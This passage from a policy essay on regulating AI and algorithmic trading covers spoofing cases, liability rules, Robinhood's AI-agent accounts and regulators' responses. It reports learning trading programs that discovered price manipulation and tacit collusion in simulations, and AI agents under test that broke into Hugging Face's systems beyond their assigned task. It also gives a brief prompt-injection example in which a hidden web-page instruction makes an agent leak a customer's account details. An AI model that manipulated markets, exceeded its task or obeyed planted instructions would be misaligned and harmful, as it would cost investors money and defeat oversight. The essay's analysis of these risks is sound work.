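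The offence of spoofing has to depend on intent because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A dealer quoting prices in hundreds of options replaces its orders all day as the market moves. An examiner who has only the order records may find it hard to tell that dealer from a spoofer.

In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a high-frequency futures trader. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog described the case as one of first impression, meaning that no earlier decision had settled how the provision applied. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 and set out the evidence. The programmer Coscia hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled those orders within a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to trade against them. Someone who wants to sell 500 contracts has no reason to cancel the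 order because the first 20 have sold, so a trader who has a program do this must have another purpose. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08 percent of the large ones did.

Coscia argued that lawful orders also come with conditions for cancelling them. The judges replied that a lawful order will trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia never meant the large orders to trade. They could make that distinction with some confidence because the jury had heard from the person who received Coscia's instructions.

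Even with a fixed program, such evidence may not be enough to convict everyone involved. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. His company's work on the software did not persuade the jury that he shared Sarao's purpose.

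### When nobody designed the tactic

Developers usually reward reinforcement-learning trading programs for making a profit. If such a program learned that it could buy at lower prices after placing large sell orders and cancelling them, an investigator would find no instruction about these decoy orders, either in the code or to its programmers.

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether a trading program could discover market manipulation on its own. Developers usually train trading programs on past prices, which stay the same whatever the program does, so the program cannot learn that its own orders move the market. Mizuta instead used a simulated market that responded to the program's trades. The program improved through a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps the most profitable variants of a strategy and combines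 them. It settled on manipulation as its best strategy, although Mizuta had not built it to manipulate the market.

An investigator could therefore ask how a firm trained its program, because a program trained only on past prices is unlikely to have learned to move prices, unless it went on learning after it started trading.

Some profitable ways of moving a price involve no false orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines markets in which an order's effect on the price is not proportional to its size. Suppose an order for one contract moves the price by one cent, but an order for nine moves it by only three. A program could buy one contract nine times, pushing the price from $100.00 to $100.09 and paying $100.05 on average, then sell all nine at once at $100.06 each. The study compares a learning program with a conventional strategy that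 estimates the market's response from data. It concludes that learning programs can exploit these disproportionate price effects in practice, and that developers need to choose rewards carefully.

The program in this example has not spoofed anyone, because every order is genuine and trades. Whether it has manipulated the market under the general rules may depend on why it placed the orders, and the only recorded reason is that it earned more that way.

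Proving recklessness instead of intent may not be enough. The CFTC's 2013 guidance says that spoofing requires more than recklessness, so a firm that ran a learning program without caring what it might do would probably escape that charge. Most US courts accept recklessness in securities fraud cases, but prosecutors would still need a person who knew about the risk. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) notes that federal enforcers have expressed confidence in existing law, but doubts that this confidence is justified for crimes that require scienter. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies the same difficulty.

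An agent built on a language model might leave better evidence than a table of learned numbers, because it can write out a plan before it acts. Its log might contain a plan to place large orders and then cancel them. That would help an investigator explain the trades, but it would not show that the customer intended them, since the customer may never have opened the log.

### Trading programs that learned not to compete

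Several learning programs can also do harm together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning programs into a simulated market to see whether they would compete. In each period the programs trade a new asset that expires when the period ends. Every program knows what the asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker who sets the price. The market maker sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders but cannot tell the two apart.

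The economists compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks: a competitive one, in which each speculator trades for its own immediate profit, and a cartel one, in which the speculators act as one monopolist. A simplified example, with figures that are not from the study, shows the difference. Two speculators can buy an asset that trades at $100 and is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

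| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One breaks the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Any profit above $16,000 is supra-competitive. If the programs averaged $17,000, they would have earned half of the extra profit a cartel could make. Their restrained trading also makes prices less accurate, since the price stops at $106 instead of $108 when the asset is worth $112.

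The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of how much it will earn from every order size in every situation, and it updates the relevant estimate after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profits count. At first the program often picks an order size at random, but over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest estimate. It can learn about its rivals only from prices and cannot communicate with them.

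Dou and colleagues found that the programs earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of conditions, and did so in two ways. When noise traders had little influence and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to punish competition. They placed small orders if the previous price had moved only moderately. After a large price move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all switched to large orders for a while. In the example, the speculator who breaks the cartel gains an extra $2,250 once, then loses $2,000 in every period of competition that follows, so the losses exceed the gain after two periods.

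None of the programs intended to threaten the others. Early on, large orders seemed most profitable because rivals were still choosing at random, but profits from them fell once every program placed large orders. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learned that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. As they began placing small orders after such moves, prices moved moderately again, so they kept placing small orders.

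This cannot work when random trading moves prices so much that nobody can tell whether a rival has traded aggressively. In such markets the programs still earned too much, because they shared a learning bias. Suppose a program estimates that a large order will earn $16,000 and a small one $15,000, with α at 0.1 and future profits ignored. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time, and the large order loses $14,000. The estimate for large orders falls to 0.9 × $16,000 − 0.1 × $14,000, or $13,000, so the program switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again. With equally good luck, the large order would have earned $46,000 and raised the estimate to $19,000. The program would then have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down.

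Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect on how the programs trade, while the effect of good luck fades. All the programs become too cautious, which makes them more profitable as a group. The economists call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". They call the punishing strategy collusion through "artificial intelligence".

More random trading weakens the kind that relies on a punishing strategy but strengthens the kind that comes from a learning bias, so a regulator who made prices harder to read might replace one with the other. Having fewer speculators strengthens both. Both make it more expensive for others to trade and leave prices further from what assets are worth.

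### How far the results apply to real markets

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning, and the objection is strongest for the learning bias, since programs that make the same mistake have not conspired. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier economists would not call this bias collusion either. Investors lose the same money whatever it is called, but the lack of an agreement makes prosecution harder, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

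A more serious objection is that the simulated market is too simple. Its speculators know exactly what each asset is worth, and the rules never change, so the programs have as long as they need to settle into a pattern. In a real market, new firms enter, trading rules change, and a manager may switch off a program that is still experimenting with real money. Competing firms also use different methods, and a large fund could build systems far more complex than the simulation's Q-learning with a small table.

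Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, answers the general form of this objection by noting that simulations can include complicated details of trading that theoretical models leave out, as well as traders who respond to a manipulator. This supports the method more than any one result. Researchers could add rival programs of different designs and let the rules change, then see whether the excess profits persist. Until they do so in more realistic markets, the work of Dou and colleagues is good evidence that learning programs can stop competing without instructions, but weak evidence of how often they do.

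Dou and Goldstein have since studied programs that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The usual way to exploit such investors is to buy first, let the rising price attract them, and sell to them before it falls back. People have long exploited this kind of predictable trading. In 1987, portfolio insurers had to sell as prices fell, and other traders sold ahead of them. A supervisor could recognise the pattern from history, but would have more trouble proving that several firms' programs had planned it together.

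Officials have begun to take these possibilities seriously. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of standing orders that other investors trade against (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall gave a similar warning in a 2024 speech, in which he called for rigorous testing and said heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. That leaves open what a head of trading must have known or done to be liable.

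### Liability without proof of intent

One proposal is strict liability, which would make a firm liable for any manipulation by a trading system it deploys, however careful the firm has been. Regulators would not need to prove intent. Firms would also have a reason to avoid systems they could not control, even if those systems passed every required test.

Unlimited liability for accidental harm would discourage some useful trading. A dealer's program is most likely to do accidental harm when prices are moving violently, which is also when other investors most need someone to trade with. To avoid liability, the dealer might program it to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, as many firms' programs did in May 2010. A regulator could limit this effect by making a careful firm give up only its profit from the manipulation.

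Strict liability also leaves open what counts as manipulation. If the offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it, removing the intent requirement leaves only a cancelled order, which is common in markets. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, therefore proposes a "harm-centric" definition based on the trading's effect on the market. European Union law already partly follows this approach. Supervisors can impose administrative penalties for orders that are likely to give a misleading signal without proving intent, although criminal penalties generally require proof of intent.

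A definition based on harm would suit learning programs, but supervisors would struggle to measure the harm. Dou and colleagues could calculate competitive profits because they had built the market themselves, but nobody can do that for real trading. Such a definition might also catch honest traders. The mutual fund that sold 75,000 futures contracts before the Flash Crash probably did more damage than Sarao, but it was hedging lawfully. The law would need an exception for trades with a legitimate reason, so supervisors would again have to determine a trade's purpose.

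Under a negligence standard, a firm would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. This is fairer to firms, but a court must decide what a careful firm would have foreseen. Early on, a firm could plausibly say that nobody expected its program to manipulate prices. Each published experiment weakens that defence, and developers who reward a program only for profit have had some warning since Mizuta's result in 2020. But a small firm may not know the research, and expert witnesses can disagree for years about what counts as reasonable testing.

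Regulators could settle part of that argument in advance by requiring specific tests. A firm might have to run its program in a simulated market that reacts to its orders, and show that the program does not profit by moving the price. To look for strategies that punish other programs, testers could force one program to place large orders for a single period and see whether the others retaliate.

The main weakness of this approach is that collusion involves several programs, and a firm can test only its own. Its competitors will not hand over theirs, and an arrangement for sharing them could make real collusion easier. A regulator could run everyone's programs together, but that would require the kind of access that trading firms fought when the CFTC asked for source code. Even then, programs that shared a learning bias would pass the retaliation test because they do not retaliate. A program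 that keeps learning may also change after it passes.

Despite these gaps, testing duties and negligence work best together. If a rule specifies the tests, a regulator can show that a firm skipped one and doesn't need to investigate anyone's state of mind. The SEC took this approach to Knight's missing capital limit. A firm that ran the tests and missed something new would face a lighter penalty or none. Some victims would go uncompensated, but the regulator could learn from the test results.

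### When no person stands behind the act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out, their assigned task never included breaching a real company.

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in those markets, and what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. Hall had written earlier that the law on manipulation has "always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*. In another earlier article in the Davis Polk series, he wrote that enforcement depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". Davis Polk reports that Hall wants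 Congress to act promptly because the alternative is the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used with cryptocurrencies.

In late September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court over the break-in. The suit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the group proved that OpenAI knew, the court could judge what people at the company knew and failed to do, without having to decide whether software can have a guilty mind.

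There may be no good replacement for scienter in a criminal conviction. Prison is meant for people who chose to do wrong, and someone whose program did something they didn't expect has not made that choice. Regulators can still cancel trades, recover profits and order a firm to switch a system off without proving a guilty mind.

If a firm learns that its program is misleading the market and leaves it running, that decision can also establish scienter. Regulators could use this by sending the firm a description of the pattern and a deadline for stopping it, then treating any repetition as knowing. A warning is useful only if someone checks what happens next, and almost five years passed between CME's warning to Sarao and his arrest. This approach would also let every system do harm once before anyone was culpable, and if the system is a retail customer's agent, the regulator might not know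 whether to warn the customer, the broker or the AI developer.

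## AI agents in retail brokerage accounts, 2026

On 27 May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that could buy and sell shares for them. According to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*, no other major consumer broker had let AI agents both trade and spend money. The agents' orders reach the market through a registered broker, like other customer orders, but the companies that build the agents mostly operate outside securities regulation.

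### How a customer connects an agent

Robinhood customers use an agent from another company. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how to connect Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, among others, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside software. Robinhood runs a server with tools for tasks such as looking up a balance or placing an order. The customer pastes the server's address into the AI service's settings, logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate "agentic" account. The customer then moves money into the account and tells the agent what to do.

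Some of Robinhood's sample instructions, such as buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2 percent in a day, would suit a conventional trading algorithm. Others leave almost every decision to the agent. In one, the user tells it to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

Robinhood (2026) described several safeguards in its launch announcement. The agent can trade only with the money in its own account. The customer gets an alert whenever the agent trades, can watch a live feed of its activity and can disconnect it with one tap. The first version handled only shares. Robinhood also introduced a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets its spending limit and can choose to approve every purchase.

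The separate account is the best of these safeguards. A customer who deposits $1,000 cannot lose more than that on shares the agent buys with the cash. Knight Capital had also set a limit on an account, but its system could not block orders that exceeded it. The alerts and the disconnect button are weaker because the customer has to notice a problem and react. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI strategies may be difficult to stop in real time. A kill switch would also cancel pending orders, but the announcement mentions only disconnecting the agent.

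The separate account does not protect the customer's information, because the agent can read the account numbers, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Suppose the customer has also connected the agent to e-mail, and it opens a web page containing hidden instructions to send those details to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent follows the instructions, the account balance stays the same and no order reaches the audit trail, so a market regulator would see nothing unusual.

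The cap on losses may also weaken as Robinhood expands the product. The company said at launch it would add options, futures and other products, and it warns customers that losses on some complex options strategies can exceed the original investment.

### How many people use it

Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript of the company's October earnings call (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said use and trading were accelerating.

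Together these figures suggest that each account averaged about $1,700 and 200 tool uses a day. The averages are rough because the two sets of figures are a month apart. A tool use may be only a price check, so the figures do not show how many orders agents placed. They also do not show whether the agents' customers made money.

The amounts are small for the market as a whole. The money in Robinhood's agentic accounts equals about 6 percent of the futures sale that preceded the Flash Crash. But if a tenth of the accounts each put a fifth of their money into the same small, little-known company, they would buy about $5 million of its shares. That could move the price sharply if only $2 million of the shares normally changed hands in a day.

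### One order and the companies behind it

Suppose a customer uses Robinhood's suggestion about little-known companies and tells the agent to trade without asking for approval. The agent reads several articles, picks a small maker of cooling equipment and asks Robinhood's server to buy $300 of its shares. A Robinhood company that is a registered broker-dealer provides the brokerage service, and a registered sister company clears the trade.

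The Market Access Rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches a market. If an AI agent confuses a company with another of a similar name, its order should still pass those checks as long as the customer has enough money and the size and price look normal.

In September Robinhood announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which works inside its own app. The customer picks a model from a list that includes OpenAI's, and must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Tenev said in October that customers could now use agents in the app, though the feature was still at an early stage. The two versions divide the work differently:

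| | Outside agent | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the model? | An AI company | An AI company on Robinhood's list |
| Who connected it to the account? | The customer | Robinhood |
| Where does the customer give instructions? | In the AI company's service | In Robinhood's app |
| Who authorises the trade? | The customer, in advance or trade by trade | The customer, trade by trade unless they turn approvals off |
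| Who chooses the share, if the instruction leaves it open? | The agent | The agent |
| Who transmits the order? | Robinhood's broker-dealers | Robinhood's broker-dealers |

Robinhood says in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' third-party agents, and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. This disclaimer reasonably describes what Robinhood can do about an agent the customer brought from elsewhere. It is less convincing for an agent inside the app, where Robinhood has selected the models and made the connection. Yet the page advertising the in-app version, *Put institutional power to work*, carries the same disclaimer.

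The in-app version should make disputes easier to investigate, because Robinhood is in a much better position to keep a record of instructions that customers give in its own app. At launch, Robinhood promised that its support staff could review exactly what a customer had asked an agent to do. But when a customer uses an outside agent, that conversation takes place in the AI company's service, and Robinhood's server receives only the agent's requests. Staff would need the customer or the AI company to supply the conversation.

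Requiring customers to approve each trade also helps, if they read what they approve. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click, and a retail customer who receives 20 requests a day may soon start approving them without reading them.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Four weeks after the launch, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins (signatories listed in Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Their letter repeats Robinhood's disclaimers almost word for word without naming the company (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The members asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July.

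| Subject | Questions | What the members asked |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC's part in the launch | 1, 2 | Did it consult the brokers and AI companies, or give anyone formal approval or guidance? |
| Safeguards | 3, 5 | Which does it require or recommend, such as limits on funds and order sizes, approvals or logs? |
| Responsibility | 4, 6, 7, 8 | What are AI developers liable for? Does using an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? When must an agent or its developer register, and what do they owe the customer? |
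| Reliability | 9, 12 | Can these models comply with securities law? Has the SEC assessed the risk that they act on invented, outdated or planted information? |
| Customer data | 10 | Do any rules limit how developers use or sell it? |
| Effects on the market | 11 | Could similar agents all trade the same way, or manipulate prices? |
| Legal powers | 13 | Are the SEC's powers sufficient, or must Congress act? |

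*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai blog, 2026) found no public reply to the letter by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. This is only weak evidence that the SEC neglected the subject, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late or in private.

Existing law partly settles some of the questions. The Market Access Rule already requires some of the safeguards. The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules under it. Robinhood's disclaimers may affect who bears a loss, but they cannot release it from duties the law imposes.

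The legal duties are less clear. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If an agent from another company picks a share, Robinhood can argue that it recommended nothing. It could make the same argument about the agent in its own app, since an outside company built the model. But customers might reasonably think that a trading tool in their broker's app, with the broker's name on it, gives the broker's recommendations.

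It is just as hard to say whether an agent's developer must register as an investment adviser. US law generally treats a company as an investment adviser if it is in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal financial newsletters fell outside this definition. An agent that reads a customer's holdings before choosing a share gives much more personal advice than a newsletter. But its developer may sell the same subscription to people who use it to write e-mails or plan holidays, which makes it less clear that the developer is in the business of giving advice about securities.

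Registering the developer would let SEC examiners inspect its records and give the developer a duty of loyalty to its clients. It might also bring almost every general AI service under rules written for investment firms, because customers can ask any such service about shares. The SEC could avoid this by applying the rules only to developers that promote their agents for trading or agree to connect them to a broker. A developer might still not be covered if its customers paste in the broker's server address themselves.

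### The proposal that the SEC withdrew

The House members urged the SEC to return to issues it had raised in a 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The SEC had worried that brokers and advisers might use software to steer customers towards choices that benefited the firm. A trading app could, for example, learn which notifications make a customer trade more often. Under the proposal, firms would have had to look for such conflicts in the technology they used with investors. They would have had to remove any conflict that put their interests ahead of the investor's, or neutralise its effect, even if they had told the customer about it.

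Opponents objected that the proposal's definition of the technology covered even ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, including the one to extend Regulation SCI to more firms.

The proposal would have been useful for the agents in Robinhood's app. Robinhood earns more when customers trade more, so an agent that traded twice as often could increase Robinhood's revenue without improving the customer's returns. Robinhood also made one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026, which gives customers a reason to choose it other than how well it invests. An examiner could have asked how Robinhood had tested for such effects.

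The SEC's proposal would have done less about outside agents, because it applied to brokers and advisers, and most AI developers are neither. It also dealt with conflicts of interest, while several of the members' questions concern honest mistakes. An agent with no financial interest in a trade can still misread an article, and thousands of unbiased agents can misread it at the same time. If the SEC revives the proposal, it will need other rules for those problems. It could also avoid the earlier objection by covering only software that chooses or places trades.

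### Atkins's case for letting the technology mature

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a May 2026 speech, Atkins rejects the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He places it in "a long line of capability-expanding tools" that includes the telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book. He accepts that people may be unable to explain an opaque model's decisions and that an error in a widely used tool could spread very quickly. But he does not want the SEC to tell firms which models to use or to write today's technology into its rules. He says firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

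Atkins's principle is clear enough when a broker builds an agent and offers it to its customers. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is much less clear when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them. Robinhood could say that the customer deployed the tool. The customer is not a regulated firm, so on that reading the principle would make nobody responsible to the SEC for the agent's conduct.

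In the same speech, Atkins notes that one piece of software in cryptocurrency markets can execute trades, manage collateral and settle transactions, although the law assigns these jobs to different kinds of firm. He therefore wants the SEC to consider formal rules on how its definitions of exchange, broker and dealer apply. An AI agent can likewise combine an adviser's work with some of a broker's, but Atkins proposes no comparable rules for agents.

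Atkins's main precedent is Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in 1998. Several companies had built electronic systems that matched buyers with sellers much as an exchange does. Registering as exchanges would have imposed heavy obligations on them, including a duty to police their members. The SEC's staff first handled the systems case by case, issuing letters that said they would not recommend enforcement. Regulation ATS then let an operator register as a broker-dealer instead, under extra conditions. Atkins concludes that the SEC did well to let the technology develop and write suitable rules once the market had matured.

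The precedent has much in its favour. Systems such as Island and Archipelago took business from the established exchanges, which improved their technology and later bought several of these rivals. Trading became cheaper for many investors over the following decade, although the smaller tick size and faster computers also contributed. Some of the new systems might never have opened if the SEC had required full exchange registration.

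Regulation ATS was also stricter than Atkins's account suggests. An operator had to notify the SEC before opening, keep records of orders and report its trading volume every quarter. A system that showed orders to its own users had to make its best prices public once it handled 5 percent of the trading in a stock. At 20 percent, it also had to give customers fair access and meet standards for capacity and reliability. The SEC could not set similar thresholds for AI agents today, because it does not know how much trading they do.

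The operators were also registered brokers, so the SEC could inspect them and order them to change their systems. It has no such routine authority over most companies that build AI agents.

### What Regulation ATS left for 2010

The new systems helped split share trading among many venues. Other rules also contributed, especially one from 2005 that generally barred a venue from trading at a worse price than another was displaying. The New York Stock Exchange handled nearly 80 percent of the trading in its listed shares in January 2005, but only about 25 percent by late 2009. The rest had gone to other exchanges, to more than 30 private trading systems and to dealers who filled orders themselves.

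Investors gained from this competition, but the SEC had not required the venues to keep a common record or coordinate their trading pauses, and both gaps mattered in the Flash Crash. The common audit trail was not completed until 2024, 26 years after the SEC adopted Regulation ATS.

The SEC could see how a common record might work before the 2010 crash. The settlement that produced the Nasdaq order record came two years before Regulation ATS. Extending that record to other shares and venues would have been difficult, but probably much cheaper than starting after 2010, when there were more venues and far more orders to collect.

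This history supports Atkins's view that new technology should be allowed into the market before regulators fully understand it, but it also suggests that he should not wait to collect records. Agreeing on a common label for agents' orders would be easier while few brokers offer a dedicated connection. The label would still miss agents that get in by unofficial routes. Robinhood's announcement alludes to such workarounds at other brokers, and an official connection gives customers a reason to stop using them, so Robinhood's launch may have made agents' trading easier to observe.

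### Guidance for firms, and the customer's own agent

FINRA has given brokers the most practical advice. In the *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report, it suggested that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and consider where a person should check an agent's work. These records would supply much of the information about an agent's trade that the audit trail leaves out.

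Ruppert's January 2026 post on agents offers suggestions and says that it creates no new requirements. It also invited firms to describe how they were approaching the technology, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Asking for feedback is a sensible way to start, especially since brokers are likely to learn about a new use before FINRA does, but the firms that reply may be the ones with the best controls.

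FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms say they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents have become more specific. They include detailed logs of what an agent does, clear authority to shut it down, and no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts.

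Robinhood gives its customers' agents access to both trading and payments. FINRA's advice seems to be about the agents that firms use in their own work, so this access does not necessarily go against it. A broker could follow the advice by keeping an employee's research agent off the trading system, and still let 150,000 customers connect their own agents to that system. The customers' agents may be riskier, because the broker has not tested them and cannot see their instructions. FINRA has a good reason to treat them differently, since customers are allowed to take risks with their own money that a firm may not take on their behalf. That reason does not apply to the effect on other investors when many agents buy shares in the same small company.

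The SEC has been less specific. Its 23 October announcement of examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year lists emerging technologies "including super intelligence" but does not mention AI agents (SEC, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, so the term gives examiners little help in checking a broker's connection to AI agents. The list also covers brokers' supervision and trading practices, and the SEC says it is not exhaustive. Examiners could therefore ask Robinhood how many orders agents place, how often customers dispute them and how many customers have turned approvals off, none of which Robinhood's public figures show.

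Robinhood has promised to let agents trade futures. If they begin doing so, the CFTC will also need a policy on them. Its chairman has hinted at rules on AI. Until such rules exist, a customer could give an agent a single instruction that has it trade shares under the SEC's rules and futures under the CFTC's, and neither agency would see the whole strategy.

Hong Kong's securities regulator has been firmer about some uses of AI and plans further guidance. In November 2024 it told licensed firms to treat using generative AI for investment recommendations or advice as high-risk. It also said that, among other precautions, a person should check the output for accuracy before it reaches the customer. Such checks would be slow and expensive for an agent that trades all day, though they could catch the confusion between two companies with similar names. With an outside agent, the customer receives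 the recommendation directly from the AI company's service, so a broker's employee could not check it first.

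## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose agents

The eight problems regulators encountered with automated trading differed in cause and outcome. Comparing them shows how quickly regulators explained each problem, how quickly they fixed it, and whether the fix lasted.

| Case | Trigger | Time to an agreed explanation | Time to a working remedy | Tested beforehand? | How it fared next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
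| Market-wide halts | Crash of October 1987 | About three months for the main report; experts never fully agreed | One year | No | Closed the market early in 1997 and ran smoothly in March 2020; China's version lasted four trading days |
| Price bands | Flash Crash of May 2010 | Nearly five months; the report missed Sarao's spoofing | Five weeks for a stopgap, four years for the full bands | Only by phasing them in | 1,278 pauses on one day in August 2015, mostly in funds |
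| Pre-trade checks | Unchecked orders from brokers' customers | Before any major failure | Mostly in force a year before Knight's loss | No | Knight had not complied; automatic limits blocked over half of Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket in 2022 |
| Audit trail | Scattered records in 2010 | 20 days to a proposal | 14 years | In stages, beside FINRA's older record | Traces orders to customers, but probably not to AI agents |
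| Rules on the program itself | Fear of faulty algorithms | No single event to explain | European rules since 2018; the CFTC dropped its plan after five years | No known trial | Citigroup never tested a trade through all its systems |
| Controlled trials | Doubts about a 1938 short-selling test | 25 years, to a critical study in 1963 | 69 years to repeal | Yes, on a third of the stocks in an index | A narrower restriction returned in 2010 |
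| Programs that learn | Simulations, with no known market failure | Understood only in simulations | None yet | No remedy to test | Unknown |
| Retail AI agents | Robinhood's launch in May 2026 | No failure to explain | None specific to agents | No remedy to test | Unknown |

Official explanations of the crashes took months, and experts kept disputing them. The speed of a remedy depended mostly on how many organisations had to change. Exchanges could pause trading in single stocks within weeks of the Flash Crash, but getting the whole industry to report to one database took 14 years. Regulators rarely tested a remedy before adopting it, and the next failure usually exposed something the remedy's designers had overlooked, such as that dealers could not value funds while trading in the underlying shares was paused.

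Regulators sometimes did prepare in advance. The SEC tried out the repeal of its short-selling test on some stocks before applying it to all of them, and American trading halts worked well in 2020 after three revisions and regular rehearsals. But acting early was not enough on its own, since the Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital failed.

Controls have also carried over poorly between similar trading settings. China copied the American trading halt but not the wide spacing between its thresholds. US exchanges extended price bands from company shares to funds, which dealers price differently. Citigroup's London desk went nine years without a block that its New York desk already used. Since a control can fail when it is moved from one stock market to another, anyone applying it to AI agents needs to know which conditions it depends on.

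### The case for borrowing from markets

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, treats the Flash Crash as an early warning about agents. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a podcast interview with the law professor Kevin Frazier, he says that automated rules that each make sense can combine badly, because each is written on the assumption that the others will stay the same. In one of his examples, two Amazon sellers kept repricing the same used book. One apparently set its price 1 percent below the other's, while the other set its price about 30 percent above the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 29 percent. At that rate, a book that began at $20 would take 47 rounds to pass $2.4 million, roughly the price Zittrain reports.

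Zittrain suspects that people did learn from such episodes but that "nobody owned putting the lesson into practice". He wants AI agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, to carry a label identifying them as agents, and to stop after a set number of steps until a person restarts them. His warning draws partly on markets, but the step limit comes from the internet, where routers discard a packet of data that has made too many hops. Regulators can therefore look for controls outside finance as well.

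Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has come closer to suggesting that regulators copy a market control. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. If many firms' agents respond to the same trigger, no single firm can see or contain the result. A market-wide halt could contain it even if no one yet understands the models. The Bank is also working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, to find out which features of agents make them trade alike.

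Breeden limits the comparison to trading. For agents that buy goods, she lists different problems: how users give consent, how to settle disputes and who is liable for a mistaken purchase.

In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod makes the most general argument for transfer, treating finance as a source of questions rather than a template. Meelod argues that a company should decide what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. The company should also know who can stop the agent and what happens to actions already under way. These questions make sense for any task, but the company still has to find the answers, which took decades in markets.

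### The case against, and bank guidance that leaves agents out

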